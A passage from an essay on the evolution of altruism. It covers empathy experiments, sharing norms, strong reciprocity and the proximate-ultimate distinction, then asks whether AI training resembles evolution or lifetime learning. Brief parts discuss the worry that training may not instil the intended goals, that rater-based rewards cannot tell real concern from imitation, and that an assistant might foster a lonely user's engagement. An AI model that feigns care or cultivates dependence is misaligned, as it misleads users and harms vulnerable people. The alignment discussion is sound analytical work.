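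Affective empathy also doesn't easily explain these rescues. An anaesthetized mouse presumably feels little that another mouse could share, so the helper may instead be reacting to a companion that doesn't respond normally. By contrast, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* that mice came to share the stress of cagemates in pain, then groomed them and licked their injuries. The same neurons underlay both the shared stress and the care, and their connection to the dopamine system made giving care rewarding.

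These experiments show what triggers helping but reveal little about what the helper wants. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, note the suspicion that rodents help for selfish reasons, such as to stop an alarming signal. People also doubt each other's motives for helping.

### Batson and "Elaine"

Human empathy relies on some of the processes that produce a person's own pain. At a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Unraveling the Neurobiology of Empathy and Compassion* (2025), the neuroscientist Claus Lamm described an experiment in which people took a placebo they believed was a painkiller. It reduced both their own pain and their empathy for someone else's, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids cancelled the effect. But Lamm stressed that feeling another's pain does not automatically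 lead to helping, because it could make someone want to leave the room rather than relieve the victim.

The psychologist Daniel Batson used the option of leaving to separate the two motives. If people help only to end their own distress, they should leave when leaving is easy, but if they want the victim to be better off, leaving won't accomplish that.

Batson and colleagues published an experiment in 1981 in which 44 female students each watched a videotape of an actress pretending to receive electric shocks at intervals. It seemed to be a live broadcast of another student, "Elaine". Elaine appeared to be suffering and said that a childhood accident with an electric fence had left her very sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

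Batson varied two things. Half the students had learned that they would have to watch only the first two rounds, so they could refuse and go. The others had to go on watching if they refused. To vary empathy, Batson also gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very like the student's own or very unlike them. The percentages who offered to take the shocks were:

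| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different from the observer | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar to the observer | 91% | 82% |

Most students who thought Elaine was unlike them helped if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 18% helped if they could leave, as one would expect of people who wanted to end their own discomfort. Most of those who thought she was like them helped whether or not they could leave. Each group had only 11 students, so the 18% was two people. A second experiment varied empathy in a different way, and when leaving was easy, 83% of the high-empathy group helped, compared with 33% of the low-empathy group.

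Critics proposed other selfish motives that would lead people to help even when they could easily leave. One proposal was that people who feel empathy expect to feel guilty, or to look bad, if they walk away. Batson's group gave people privacy or a good excuse for refusing, and those with high empathy still tended to help. Another was that people who feel empathy want the pleasure of having been the one who helped, but they were just as pleased when the victim's trouble ended without them. Robert Cialdini and colleagues suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. Tests of this have given conflicting results.

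Cialdini's group later argued that empathy blurs the line between oneself and the victim, so that helping the victim is partly helping oneself. In their data, the link between empathy and helping disappeared once they controlled for this feeling of oneness, but Batson's group looked for the same effect and did not find it. The original design also did not account for the fact that a person who leaves the room can still be upset by the memory. In 2009, Stocks and colleagues led some participants to believe they would soon forget the victim, and those with high empathy were still willing to help.

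The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's long review of this work credits Batson with real progress but leaves the question open. The experiments have ruled out selfish explanations mostly one at a time, and a defender of egoism can combine them or suggest another. Even so, the simplest interpretation is that people who feel empathy for a victim want the victim's suffering to end. It is less flattering that a questionnaire about values and interests was enough to turn most people's concern for Elaine on or off.

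### Learning what to share

By 18 months, toddlers in many cultures will pick up an object an adult has dropped, or open a door for someone struggling with it. The psychologist Felix Warneken told the National Academies workshop that they do so without reward, and that children rewarded for helping help less once the rewards stop. In Warneken's view, children begin as naive altruists and social experience then shapes them. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* concludes nearly the opposite, that young children start out markedly selfish.

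Much of the disagreement may arise because each side measures a different behavior. Fetching a pen takes a toddler only a few steps, but sharing means giving up something the child wants to keep. Societies also differ most in sharing, and *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* reports that these differences begin to widen at about 7 to 10 years of age.

House and colleagues (2020) studied why people help in eight very different societies by giving them simple choices about whether to share a reward with another person. Adults' choices matched what other members of their society judged to be right. The researchers also told children about new rules, some of which favoured generosity and some of which did not. In all eight societies, children became more responsive to such rules in middle childhood, and at about the same time their sharing began to differ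 from one society to another. The capacity to take up a norm thus seems to develop similarly across societies, even though the norms children learn vary.

Children notice norms well before they follow costly ones. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* describes three-year-olds who saw an adult use an object in a particular way just once, then protested when somebody used it differently. In another study, German children aged six to nine shared more when an adult told them they could share as they thought they ought to than when the adult told them to share as they wished. The children evidently knew the norm in both cases, but it affected them more when they had it in mind.

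This responsiveness continues into adult life. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* cites research on the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who often move between camps. Some camps remained more cooperative than others despite this movement. A natural explanation is that newcomers adopt the habits of the camp they join. If so, a person's generosity will depend partly on which camp they are living in.

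### Help without a genetic benefit

Selection can favour a cue that is sometimes wrong. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an act of help leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more, and that a fraction *p* of the children one grows up with are full siblings and the rest are unrelated. The average value of helping a housemate, weighted by relatedness, is *p* × 1/2 × 3, or 1.5*p*. This exceeds the loss of one offspring whenever *p* is more than two-thirds. If nine housemates in ten are siblings, selection favours helping them all (1.35 against 1), unless the helper has a better way to tell them apart. One act of help in ten then brings the helper's genes no benefit, but the helper feels the same each time because the cue is the same.

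Adoption fits this account well. An adopted baby is as small and helpless as any other, cries the same way, and lives with its new family for years. Sznycer and colleagues describe a similar case in Israeli kibbutzim, collective settlements where unrelated children grew up together in groups. They came to treat each other somewhat like siblings and were more altruistic to those they had lived with longer.

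Pets supply many of the same cues. A puppy has a large head and big eyes, whimpers when left alone, and depends on its owner for food. Its owner may spend more on it than on a cousin, though owner and dog share no recent ancestor and the dog will never repay the money. Dogs may exploit human care somewhat as cuckoos exploit the care of other birds, since dogs that were good at drawing care from people would have left more puppies.

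People may give to strangers because of distress, a learned norm or both. The students who offered to take Elaine's shocks had never met her and could expect nothing in return. However, some help that looks like a by-product does have an evolutionary benefit for the helper. In many traditional societies people mostly adopt the children of relatives, and a donor whose gift is public may gain a reputation that attracts partners. The by-product explanation is strongest when the recipient is unrelated, nobody else knows about the help and no return is possible.

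Because animals rely on cues, they can also fail to help their own kind. In a later experiment by Bartal's group, white rats that had lived from birth among black-and-white rats freed black-and-white strangers from the tube but left white strangers inside.

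## Can the two kinds of explanation be kept apart?

People sometimes help strangers who can never repay them. They will also pay to punish strangers, though they seem to gain even less from that. Biologists and economists disagree about why, and part of the disagreement is about whether proximate and ultimate explanations can be separated.

### Paying to punish

Economists study this behaviour with the public goods game. Suppose four players have £10 each and can put any of it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each pound in the pot returns 40p to every player. The group gains 60p from each pound, but the player who contributed it loses 60p. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing and takes a share of what the others put in.

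The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran a game of this kind in which players could also pay to punish anyone who contributed too little. Each game was a one-off, so punishers could not benefit if the player they punished behaved better later. Vromen (2017), in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, reports that about 84% of the players punished somebody at least once. Contributions usually decline over a series of such games, but they rose when players could punish.

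Fehr and others took such results as evidence of strong reciprocity, a readiness to reward and punish others even when doing so leaves one worse off overall. They argued that this disposition sustains human cooperation and that neither kin selection nor Trivers's theory of reciprocity can account for it. In 2004 Dominique de Quervain, Fehr and colleagues scanned people's brains to find out what motivates them to punish when they get no material benefit. They proposed that punishing is satisfying.

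West, El Mouden and Gardner objected in *Sixteen common misconceptions about the evolution of cooperation in humans* (2011) that this confuses the two kinds of explanation. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West made the same objection in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*. A taste for punishing cheats is a proximate mechanism. It may well explain why someone punishes, but a person who punishes ends up with less than one who leaves it to others, so it is puzzling that selection didn't remove the taste. Kurzban summarizes the objection in *The Last Word On Ultimate Explanations?* (2011): a predisposition to reward cooperators can't explain why a predisposition to cooperate spread.

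Vromen thinks the critics misread the brain-scanning paper. "Why" can be a question about motives, as when a reporter asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks and he said that was where the money was. De Quervain and colleagues were also asking about motives, and they referred readers to other researchers' published models for the evolution of punishment. Vromen seems right about this paper, but also concedes that supporters of strong reciprocity have helped cause the confusion. They often describe Trivers's reciprocity as if it were a selfish motive, although Trivers offered an ultimate explanation and suggested that gratitude and moral anger were among the emotions that might carry it out.

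The supporters do have ultimate explanations of strong reciprocity, most of which begin with culture. If a group already has norms about sharing, and its members refuse to share food or have children with people who break them, then people who readily internalize norms will leave more descendants. Norms that make everyone share also reduce what a selfish member can gain at others' expense, which weakens selection against altruists within the group. Researchers disagree about whether this happened. Some critics doubt that uncoordinated punishment by individuals could have evolved before central authority existed. Outside the laboratory, communities mostly rely on institutions that coordinate punishment and reduce the burden on those who punish.

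### Generosity in one-off meetings

The case for strong reciprocity assumes that selection for ordinary reciprocity would have produced people who refuse to help anyone they don't expect to meet again. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) tested this assumption in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* and found it false.

Nobody can be certain of never meeting someone again, so an individual that decides whether to help can make two kinds of mistake. If it helps someone it will never see again, it loses the cost of one act. If it refuses someone it would have met many times, it may lose a whole series of exchanges. Let *q* be the chance that the two will meet again, and *n* the average number of meetings if they do. Helping costs *c* now. If the partner is willing to help too, refusing forfeits *n* − 1 later exchanges, each worth *b* − *c*. Helping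 therefore pays when

*q*(*n* − 1)(*b* − *c*) > *c*.

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and an average of five meetings, *q* only has to exceed 1/8, so an individual that is 85% sure it will never see its partner again should still help. With an average of ten meetings, it should help even if it is 94% sure.

Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 randomly paired agents over 10,000 generations. In the runs described here, half of the pairs met only once, and help gave the recipient three times what the helper lost. Each agent saw a number that stood for the clues a person might have about whether they will meet someone again, such as being far from home or hearing a familiar accent. The number tended to be higher in pairs that would meet again, but the numbers for the two kinds of pair overlapped a lot. An agent could either play tit-for-tat or never help, and agents with higher payoffs left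 more offspring.

In the first set of simulations, the agents drew the best possible conclusion from their clue. In the first generation, agents that concluded a meeting was a one-off almost never helped, but the tendency to help despite that belief was free to evolve, and it increased. In one version, the belief was wrong only 16% of the time, yet agents that held it evolved to help 87% of the time when repeated interactions lasted five rounds on average, and 96% of the time when they lasted ten. When clearer clues cut the error to 7%, agents that held the belief still helped 47% of the time with an average of ten rounds.

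In the second set, the agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed before believing a meeting would be repeated could evolve. They became very reluctant to conclude a meeting was a one-off, and ended up helping in about 60% of real one-off meetings and refusing in only 1% of repeated ones.

Generosity did not evolve in the simulations where repeated interactions were short and the benefits small. The result also depends on how much an agent loses by refusing to cooperate at first. If partners were forgiving, an agent could refuse at first and repair the relationship later, and Luke McNally and Colin Tanner raised roughly this objection. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) replied that selection should generally favour generosity wherever cooperation is beneficial and one-off meetings are hard to identify, whether or not the strategies are forgiving. The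 model contains no punishment, so it accounts for generosity towards strangers better than for Fehr and Gächter's results. It also shows only that selection for reciprocity could have made people generous in one-off meetings, and human generosity may have other sources.

The model does remove one argument against reciprocity as an ultimate explanation. An agent in the first set of simulations helps even though it believes, usually correctly, that it will get nothing back, yet its disposition to help spread because of repayment. Similarly, when a player in a laboratory gains nothing by being generous, we can't tell from this whether the player's ancestors gained by being disposed to generosity.

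### Causes that run both ways

The distinction has helped to clear up confusion so far, but some biologists think it is flawed. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) argue in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* that Mayr's migrating bird was an unusually convenient example, because causation runs only from the environment to the bird. Winter favours birds that fly south, and their migration has no effect on the winter.

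The two kinds of explanation overlap in the case of the peacock's tail. Peahens' preference for certain tails is part of the proximate explanation of how they choose mates, and it is also part of the tail's ultimate explanation because it causes selection on the tail. The preference itself evolved because males with different tails differed in ways that affected fitness. Earthworms likewise alter the soil they live in, which has influenced the evolution of the organs that regulate their water balance. People who planted crops created breeding grounds for mosquitoes, and the resulting malaria favoured genes for resistance to it. Development can also steer evolution, because the way an animal grows makes some new variants more likely to appear than others.

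Jonathan Birch, in *How cooperation became the norm*, describes how such feedback might have produced human punishment. Punishment probably helped to stabilize the first cooperative norms, but people now punish largely because they have norms and feel anger when someone breaks them, so it is hard to see which came first. Birch suggests three stages:

1. Individuals retaliated violently against rivals who stole from them or challenged them, as chimpanzees do. Retaliation benefited the retaliator by deterring further theft.
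2. Anyone who could predict what would provoke retaliation was now better off. Selection therefore favoured a capacity to learn the local rules and a motive to follow them.
3. People with this capacity could also learn rules about retaliation itself. They began to think that some acts deserved a violent response, and retaliation turned into punishment.

Other apes may have stayed at the first stage because they are much worse at learning from each other. The story is conjecture, but it shows how one generation's psychology can become the selection pressure on the next.

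The philosopher Brett Calcott rejects the distinction more firmly. *Why the Proximate-Ultimate Distinction Is Misleading* (Calcott 2013) applies the criticism to the evolution of cooperation. Calcott considers the two kinds of explanation a false dichotomy that hides another important question about evolutionary change, and has written elsewhere about "lineage explanations", which describe how one biological mechanism changed into another. Birch's three stages come close to being a lineage explanation, since they don't describe how punishment works today and do more than name the advantage it brought. This is a good reason to keep Tinbergen's four questions, one of which is about a trait's earlier forms, rather than rely on Mayr's two alone.

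It is a weaker reason to abandon the distinction. Vromen reports a reply by Thomas Dickins and Robert Barton, who point out that the causes in these examples act one after another. Retaliation came first, then selection for learning rules, then punishment. A biologist can explain each step separately, and needs the distinction even to say that a proximate mechanism altered the selection pressures that followed. In a later paper, *More on how and why*, Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2012) agree that the difference between "how" and "why" still has explanatory value. They object to the further rule that ultimate explanations may not mention proximate processes, and *Mayr and Tinbergen* argues that Mayr never meant to lay down such a rule.

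Much of the trouble comes from the word "ultimate". Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, notes that biologists use "proximate" and "ultimate" for two distinctions, one between immediate and historical causes and the other between mechanism and function. He would drop the term "ultimate cause". Vromen would keep both terms but apply them only to explanations, so the peahen's preference would no longer have to be classed as a proximate or ultimate cause. It can appear in a proximate explanation of her choice and in an ultimate explanation of the peacock's tail because the two explanations concern different traits in different animals.

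The questions therefore stay distinct as long as it is clear which trait they concern, in whom and when. But the critics are right that a biologist often can't answer one without knowing something about the other. Someone who knew only the payoffs of punishment could not predict that it would evolve in humans but not in chimpanzees, if that difference depends on how well each species learns from others.

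### Where culture belongs

Learned norms are harder to classify as proximate or ultimate explanations. A hunter may share meat with the whole camp because he grew up with a norm of sharing. His learning is a proximate explanation of the sharing, and his capacity to learn has an ultimate explanation, as with the gosling that learns which animal to follow. But neither explains why his camp has this norm when another camp lets hunters keep what they kill.

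Laland and colleagues think cultural evolution can answer that question. Norms vary, and people learn them from each other, adopting some more often or keeping them longer. Norms thus have something like their own fitness, which depends on how many people acquire them. A norm might spread because people imitate a successful hunter who follows it, or because groups that follow it prosper and attract imitators. On this view, an account of the norm's cultural fitness is an ultimate explanation.

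West and his allies disagree, holding that cultural transmission is a proximate mechanism and that an ultimate explanation has to refer to genetic evolution. Linguists have had the same argument about grammar. One study of the family trees of languages concluded that cultural evolution is the main influence on word order. Critics of such explanations reply that an ultimate explanation would have to show how producing particular utterances affects inclusive fitness. This is a strange requirement for word order, since there is little reason to think that the position of the verb affects how many children speakers have.

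Another objection is that culture may not resemble natural selection closely enough. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that people rarely copy an idea exactly. They reconstruct it from what they see and hear, and their existing psychology biases the result. A norm could then become common because many people reshape different norms into the same one, rather than because more people copied it than its rivals. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd accept that such biases exist, but have shown that the usual mathematics of selection can include them and that strong biases may speed selection up.

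The two sides may agree about what happened. Both can accept that people learned to keep cattle for milk, and that dairying then favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood. Vromen suggests they differ mainly about where an ultimate explanation should begin. West's side would start with a population that already drinks milk, while Laland's would also include how the population came to drink it.

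Cultural transmission needs a place in both kinds of explanation. It is how an individual acquires a norm, which is a proximate matter. It also makes some norms more common than others, and explaining how it does so answers the same kind of question as an ultimate explanation, but about the norm's success rather than anyone's reproduction. It is clearest to call this process *cultural selection* and to keep the unqualified term "ultimate explanation" for genetic selection.

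The difference matters because a behaviour can succeed culturally without succeeding genetically. If people learn mostly from prestigious people, who also have more children, cultural and genetic selection will tend to favour the same behaviour. But a rule of celibacy for priests can last for centuries, even though the priests who keep it leave no children, because each generation of priests teaches it to the next. A norm can also spread through writing to learners who share no genes with anyone who ever followed it, including language models trained on human text.

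## What would the two kinds of explanation be for an AI system?

A woman tells an AI assistant that her mother died last week and that she can't sleep. The assistant says it is sorry, asks what her mother was like, and gives no advice until she asks for it. Why does it respond this way?

In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed using Tinbergen's scheme to answer such questions. They applied it to machines of all kinds, including trading programs and driverless cars, and said that computer scientists had learned much more about the mechanisms and development of AI systems than about their function and evolution. Later work on language models has taken up parts of the proposal. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has a chapter on how such models behave, and a basic model's behaviour is the text it produces. *Position* (2026) cites Tinbergen's four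 questions in arguing that fully understanding a complex behavioural system, animal or machine, requires studying its behaviour directly.

### Four answers about one reply

The mechanism starts when a program splits the woman's message into short pieces and turns each into a list of numbers. The network passes these through many layers, which combine information from different parts of the message, and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. The program picks one piece, adds it to the conversation and runs the network again, until the reply is complete. The same steps would produce a reply about tax law, so a useful mechanistic explanation has to identify the internal activity that makes this reply consoling. For example, researchers could look for a pattern in the network that represents her grief and test whether altering it changes the reply.

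The question about development is how the network came to work like that. Its pretraining text included condolence letters, novels and forum posts by bereaved people. After pretraining alone, it might have continued the woman's message with another paragraph of her story, because such posts often continue that way. Training on sample conversations then made it answer as an assistant, and reinforcement learning made some kinds of answer more likely than others. Developers can study this development more easily than psychologists can study a child's, because they can save a copy of the weights at each stage and give every copy the same message.

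The question about function, or survival value, needs adapting because an assistant has no offspring. Rahwan and colleagues look instead at the consequences that lead people to keep a machine or copy its behaviour. Consoling replies may have earned high scores in training, and users who felt understood may have kept paying for the product. Such pressures can also favour behaviour that nobody would choose for its own sake. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of social media sites, which may help fake news spread by maximizing engagement but may go out of business if they don't maximize it. A company might likewise keep an assistant whose sympathy keeps a lonely person talking, whether or not that is good for her.

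A behaviour's function is still not the same as its motive. The company's profit doesn't show that the assistant's concern is fake, any more than the spread of genes shows that a parent's love is fake. The profit doesn't show that the concern is real, either. The AI case is more complicated than the biological one because developers, unlike natural selection, have purposes. They may have wanted a kind assistant, a popular one or both, and training may have produced something else.

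*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the training objective to the evolutionary pressures on an organism, and points out that we understand this one aspect of AI systems well because people define it explicitly. That is true of pretraining, but less true of the training behind the consoling reply. If people rated the replies, the explicit objective was high ratings, but someone would have to investigate which features of a reply earned them.

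Tinbergen's remaining question is about descent. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of the human hand, which evolved from the fin of a bony fish and still has an internal structure that only this history explains. The assistant descends partly from earlier models, since developers reuse their code, network designs and data, and sometimes train new models on text that those models wrote. It also descends from human culture. People comforted the bereaved long before language models existed, and phrases such as "I'm sorry for your loss" spread from speaker to speaker and eventually into the training text. A full history of the reply therefore includes the evolution of human sympathy, although the network has no genes.

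### Is training more like evolution or more like growing up?

Rahwan and colleagues classify training as development, which makes it part of the proximate explanation. Many people who write about AI safety instead compare training to evolution, which would make it part of the ultimate explanation.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes describes the analogy between evolution and the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Training a program to play Pac-Man with reinforcement learning involves two algorithms. The inner algorithm takes the screen as input and chooses moves, while the outer one is the learning algorithm, which repeatedly edits the inner one so that it plays better. The human brain came from a similar process, with natural selection as the outer algorithm and the brain as the inner one. On this view, the outer algorithm designs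 the inner one, and engineers may end up with a mind they can run but don't understand.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the comparison between evolution and training in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* summarizes their argument: evolution optimized humans purely for reproductive fitness, yet people are happy to use condoms, so we shouldn't expect training to instil the intended goals any more reliably.

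Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome to the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult to the trained program. The only counterpart to evolution is then the engineers. "This is intelligent design, not evolution!" Byrnes writes. The computer scientist Pierre Baldi similarly compares built-in features of the architecture to evolution's role in human morality, and the later stages of training to the role of parents and other role models in a child's life.

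| In humans | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers' work on the design |
| The genome | The trained weights | The code, including the architecture and reward function |
| Learning within a lifetime | What the model picks up while in use | Training |
| An adult's behaviour | The trained model's behaviour | The trained model's behaviour |

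In the case of the grieving user, a rater's approval is the counterpart of reproductive success if training is compared to evolution, and something like a parent's praise if training is compared to a lifetime. Within the conversation, the assistant can pick up the mother's name from one message and use it in the next, though its weights normally stay the same. This is a very short lifetime of learning under the first comparison, but more like an adult keeping a few facts in mind under the second.

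### What can genes specify?

The case for the lifetime comparison rests partly on the claim that evolution gave people a learning process and some drives, and that their adult values then developed from experience.

A common argument for this claim is that the genome is too small to specify an adult mind. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Recording even one bit about each would take more than ten thousand times that space, so the genome can't list them one by one, and most of the detail has to come from general rules of growth and from learning.

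The genome is too small to hold a complete blueprint of the brain, but its size doesn't rule out an inborn list of values. A description of what most people care about might fit into a few pages, and the genome's 750 megabytes is enough for hundreds of thousands of pages.

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the AI researcher Alex Turner makes an argument that doesn't depend on size. The direct way for genes to make people afraid of death would be to build a circuit that detects thoughts about death and responds with fear. But people learn the concept of death, and the neurons that encode it are probably not in a predictable place, so the genome has nowhere to attach the circuit in advance. Engineers who wanted an AI to value trees would have the same problem. Before training, they can't write code that reads how many trees the AI believes there are, because they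 don't know how the network will represent trees.

Raw sensory signals always arrive along the same nerves, so genes could wire a crude detector for cute faces to cells in the eye and have it trigger a reward. Turner infers that the genome hard-codes fairly simple machinery like this, and that concern for other people develops from it through learning.

Turner thinks no circuit is wired to detect the concept of a person in the rough area of the brain where it usually forms. Turner argues that the brains of people born blind are organized very differently, so such a circuit would miss the concept in them. If the circuit were an important reason why people care about each other, people born blind would care less. After revising the estimate in both directions, Turner put the chance that genes have direct access to several interesting mental events at about 3%.

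That seems too confident, because genes may also reach a learned concept indirectly. One commenter on the essay calls this proxy matching. A simple inborn circuit only has to pick out roughly the right thing during an early period, after which a learned circuit can take over its role. Imprinting, as in Mayr's gosling, works like this. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides's study of siblings points the same way. A child has to learn to recognize its mother before it can see that she is caring for a newborn. If that sight does feed an evolved estimate of kinship, then evolved machinery can use something learned.

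*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to challenge the claim by Turner and another AI researcher, Quintin Pope, that human values are not a complicated set of hard-coded drives. Genetic differences between people partly account for differences in what they value. But Turner and Pope's claim doesn't require genes to be irrelevant to values. People could inherit drives of different strengths, or learn in slightly different ways, and end up with different values. Innate drives also don't all have to be present at birth. One reply to the critique points out that sex drive increases at puberty because of development rather than learning.

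### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

Byrnes has worked the idea into a theory of the whole brain. In *Two subsystems*, part of an online series last revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain into regions that learn from scratch and regions that don't. The first group, the *learning subsystem*, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience, much like that of a neural network that starts with random weights. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *steering subsystem*, which contains inborn reactions and drives.

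The steering subsystem produces some behavior on its own. For example, a mouse doesn't have to learn to run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is usually a diving bird. The steering subsystem also sends the learning subsystem rewards and other signals that shape what it learns. Squirrels and people have broadly similar cortexes, but a squirrel may get an internal reward for burying nuts while a person gets one for being admired. The neurons that Kohl and colleagues switched on to make mice groom pups are in the hypothalamus, so they belong to the steering subsystem.

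Writing in Asterisk, the neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone summarises the theory by saying that evolution "built a teacher inside the same brain". He adds that the teacher doesn't simply reward survival and reproduction because those signals would come far too late, when the animal had already died or failed to mate. Food, warmth, play and company are rewarding much earlier, and animals that pursue them tend to survive and reproduce. In this theory, selection for fitness shapes the proximate drives, and the drives shape adult behaviour through learning.

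It also needs to explain how a crude inborn drive can respond to a learned idea. A scientist feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires, but no inborn circuit can represent "colleague". Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains circuits called Thought Assessors, which each learn to predict one of the steering subsystem's signals. On this account, laughter begins as a reaction to mild danger in a safe setting, such as tickling. A Thought Assessor learns which activity in the cortex tends to come before laughing. Over the years that activity becomes more abstract, until a joke can make someone laugh as tickling once did.

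Some evidence supports the division. Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types. One would expect this if evolution had put most of its species-specific instructions there. But it isn't strong evidence for the steering role, because these regions also regulate breathing, temperature and much else that might need specialized cells. Marblestone acknowledges that the theory is far from validated in its details, and that developers don't train language models this way. The theory fits an AI with a separate, permanent source of drives much better than one whose developers apply a reward during training and then fix the weights.

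### How well does each comparison fit?

The two comparisons make different claims about what gets selected, what gets passed on and how much control the designer has.

Natural selection needs a population whose members leave different numbers of offspring. Gradient descent works on a single network, which makes it closer to a brain adjusting its connections after a mistake. Reinforcement learning looks more like selection, because the network produces various replies and the high-scoring kinds become more common, but the same is true of a child who tries out various remarks and repeats those that earn praise. The process most like natural selection happens outside training, when companies build several models, keep the ones that do well and copy each other's successes.

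Inheritance fits neither comparison well. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) attributes the difference between learning and evolution to what survives death. An animal learns throughout its life, but everything it learned is lost when it dies, and only slight changes in gene frequency reach the next generation. If a brain makes two updates a second, as Pope supposes, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Gradient descent has no comparable loss between steps, because each step starts from the weights the last one left.

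On the other hand, a network's learning can be copied, unlike a person's. Developers can put the finished weights on any number of machines or use them as the starting point for a new model, as if children were born with their parents' memories. Rahwan and colleagues similarly point out that a single software update can spread an improvement to millions of driverless cars at once.

The lifetime comparison is also weak because a newborn already has a steering subsystem that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a network starts pretraining with random weights. The only signal the network then gets is its error in predicting text. If inborn drives help make people kind, nothing in pretraining corresponds to them, although the text describes their effects throughout.

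Developers have much more control over the outcome than evolution had. Evolution could affect what people learn only by changing their genes, and it could not correct a particular person who was learning the wrong thing. Pope argues that an AI developer would have to do something bizarre to recreate this situation: set up a learner whose objective leaves out what the developer wants, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. In practice, developers can reward the behaviour they want, check the model during training, and go back to an earlier copy if they dislike the result. A commenter on Byrnes's *Sharp left turn discourse* adds that evolution gave people only crude desires for things like food and comfort, while developers can train a model on a detailed written specification of its behaviour.

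This is why *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes a third comparison. A breeder who wants tame dogs can breed from the tamest ones, while under natural selection tameness spreads only if tame dogs happen to leave more offspring. But neither a breeder nor an AI developer writes the resulting mind directly. Developers choose the text, the examples and the scores, and gradient descent sets the weights. Byrnes replies to the commenter that a model trained to be obedient may not stay obedient if its ideas and options change greatly.

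Pope also reinterprets the example of contraception. Modern people grew up in the modern world and learned from it, so ancestral and modern humans are more like two separate training runs on different data than one model trained in one environment and released into another. This weakens the analogy as evidence that a trained model will pursue different goals once people start using it. The example is still a warning for whoever writes the reward function, because modern people have much the same inborn drives as their ancestors, and in new surroundings those drives led to far fewer children than people could have had.

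Overall, training resembles lifetime learning more than evolution, so it is best treated as part of the proximate explanation of the assistant's reply, as Rahwan and colleagues treat it. The counterpart of the ultimate explanation is an account of why developers chose that design, reward and training text, and why they kept the resulting model. Training still resembles evolution in one important way, since nobody designed the inside of the trained network.

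### What would count as repeating the history?

People who disagree about whether an AI would have to repeat the selective history behind human altruism may be picturing different events.

If training is the AI counterpart of evolution, recreating the evolutionary history of altruism would require a different kind of training. Developers would need a population of agents that leave copies of themselves, and payoffs under which helpers leave more copies than others. They might arrange for help to go mostly to agents with the same weights, so that *rb* exceeds *c*, or for the same agents to meet again often enough that *w* is at least *c*/*b*. An ordinary assistant has a very different history, in which training favored the replies that raters liked.

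That difference affects Sober's argument that selection favours parents who really care over parents who pretend. Children need care even when nobody else is watching, and those who don't get it are less likely to survive, so pretending is a poor strategy for a parent. But a rater sees only the reply. If real concern and a convincing imitation produce the same words, they get the same score, so the reward gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

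If training is like a lifetime, engineers have already taken over the role of natural selection. Repeating evolutionary history would mean running a long search for a genome when they could write the code themselves. They would instead need to reproduce something closer to a childhood, with a reward function that plays the role of human social drives and experiences for the network to learn from. Someone with this view can accept that kin selection and reciprocity explain why people have those drives, and still consider *rb* > *c* irrelevant to building an AI.

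## Would an AI have to go through the selection that produced human altruism?

The selection that produced human altruism could matter to AI in two ways. It might be *sufficient*, so that a population of AI agents under the same pressures would come to care about others. Developers could then produce altruistic AI by recreating those pressures, though this would be expensive. Or it might be *necessary*, so that no AI could care about others without going through something like it.

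### Altruism in 33 numbers

The simulated robots that followed Hamilton's rule are a clean test of what a history of selection produces by itself. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, groups of eight small robots searched for food in an arena half a metre across and pushed it to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item either kept a reward worth *c*, or gave it up and the other seven split a reward worth *b*.

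A tiny neural network controlled each robot. Six sensors fed three intermediate neurons, which fed three output neurons. Two of the outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot shared. The robot's genome was the strengths of the 33 connections. These strengths were random at first, so the robots moved aimlessly and shared about half of the little they delivered. The researchers ran 500 generations of selection on 200 groups, and robots with higher scores were more likely to pass on their genomes.

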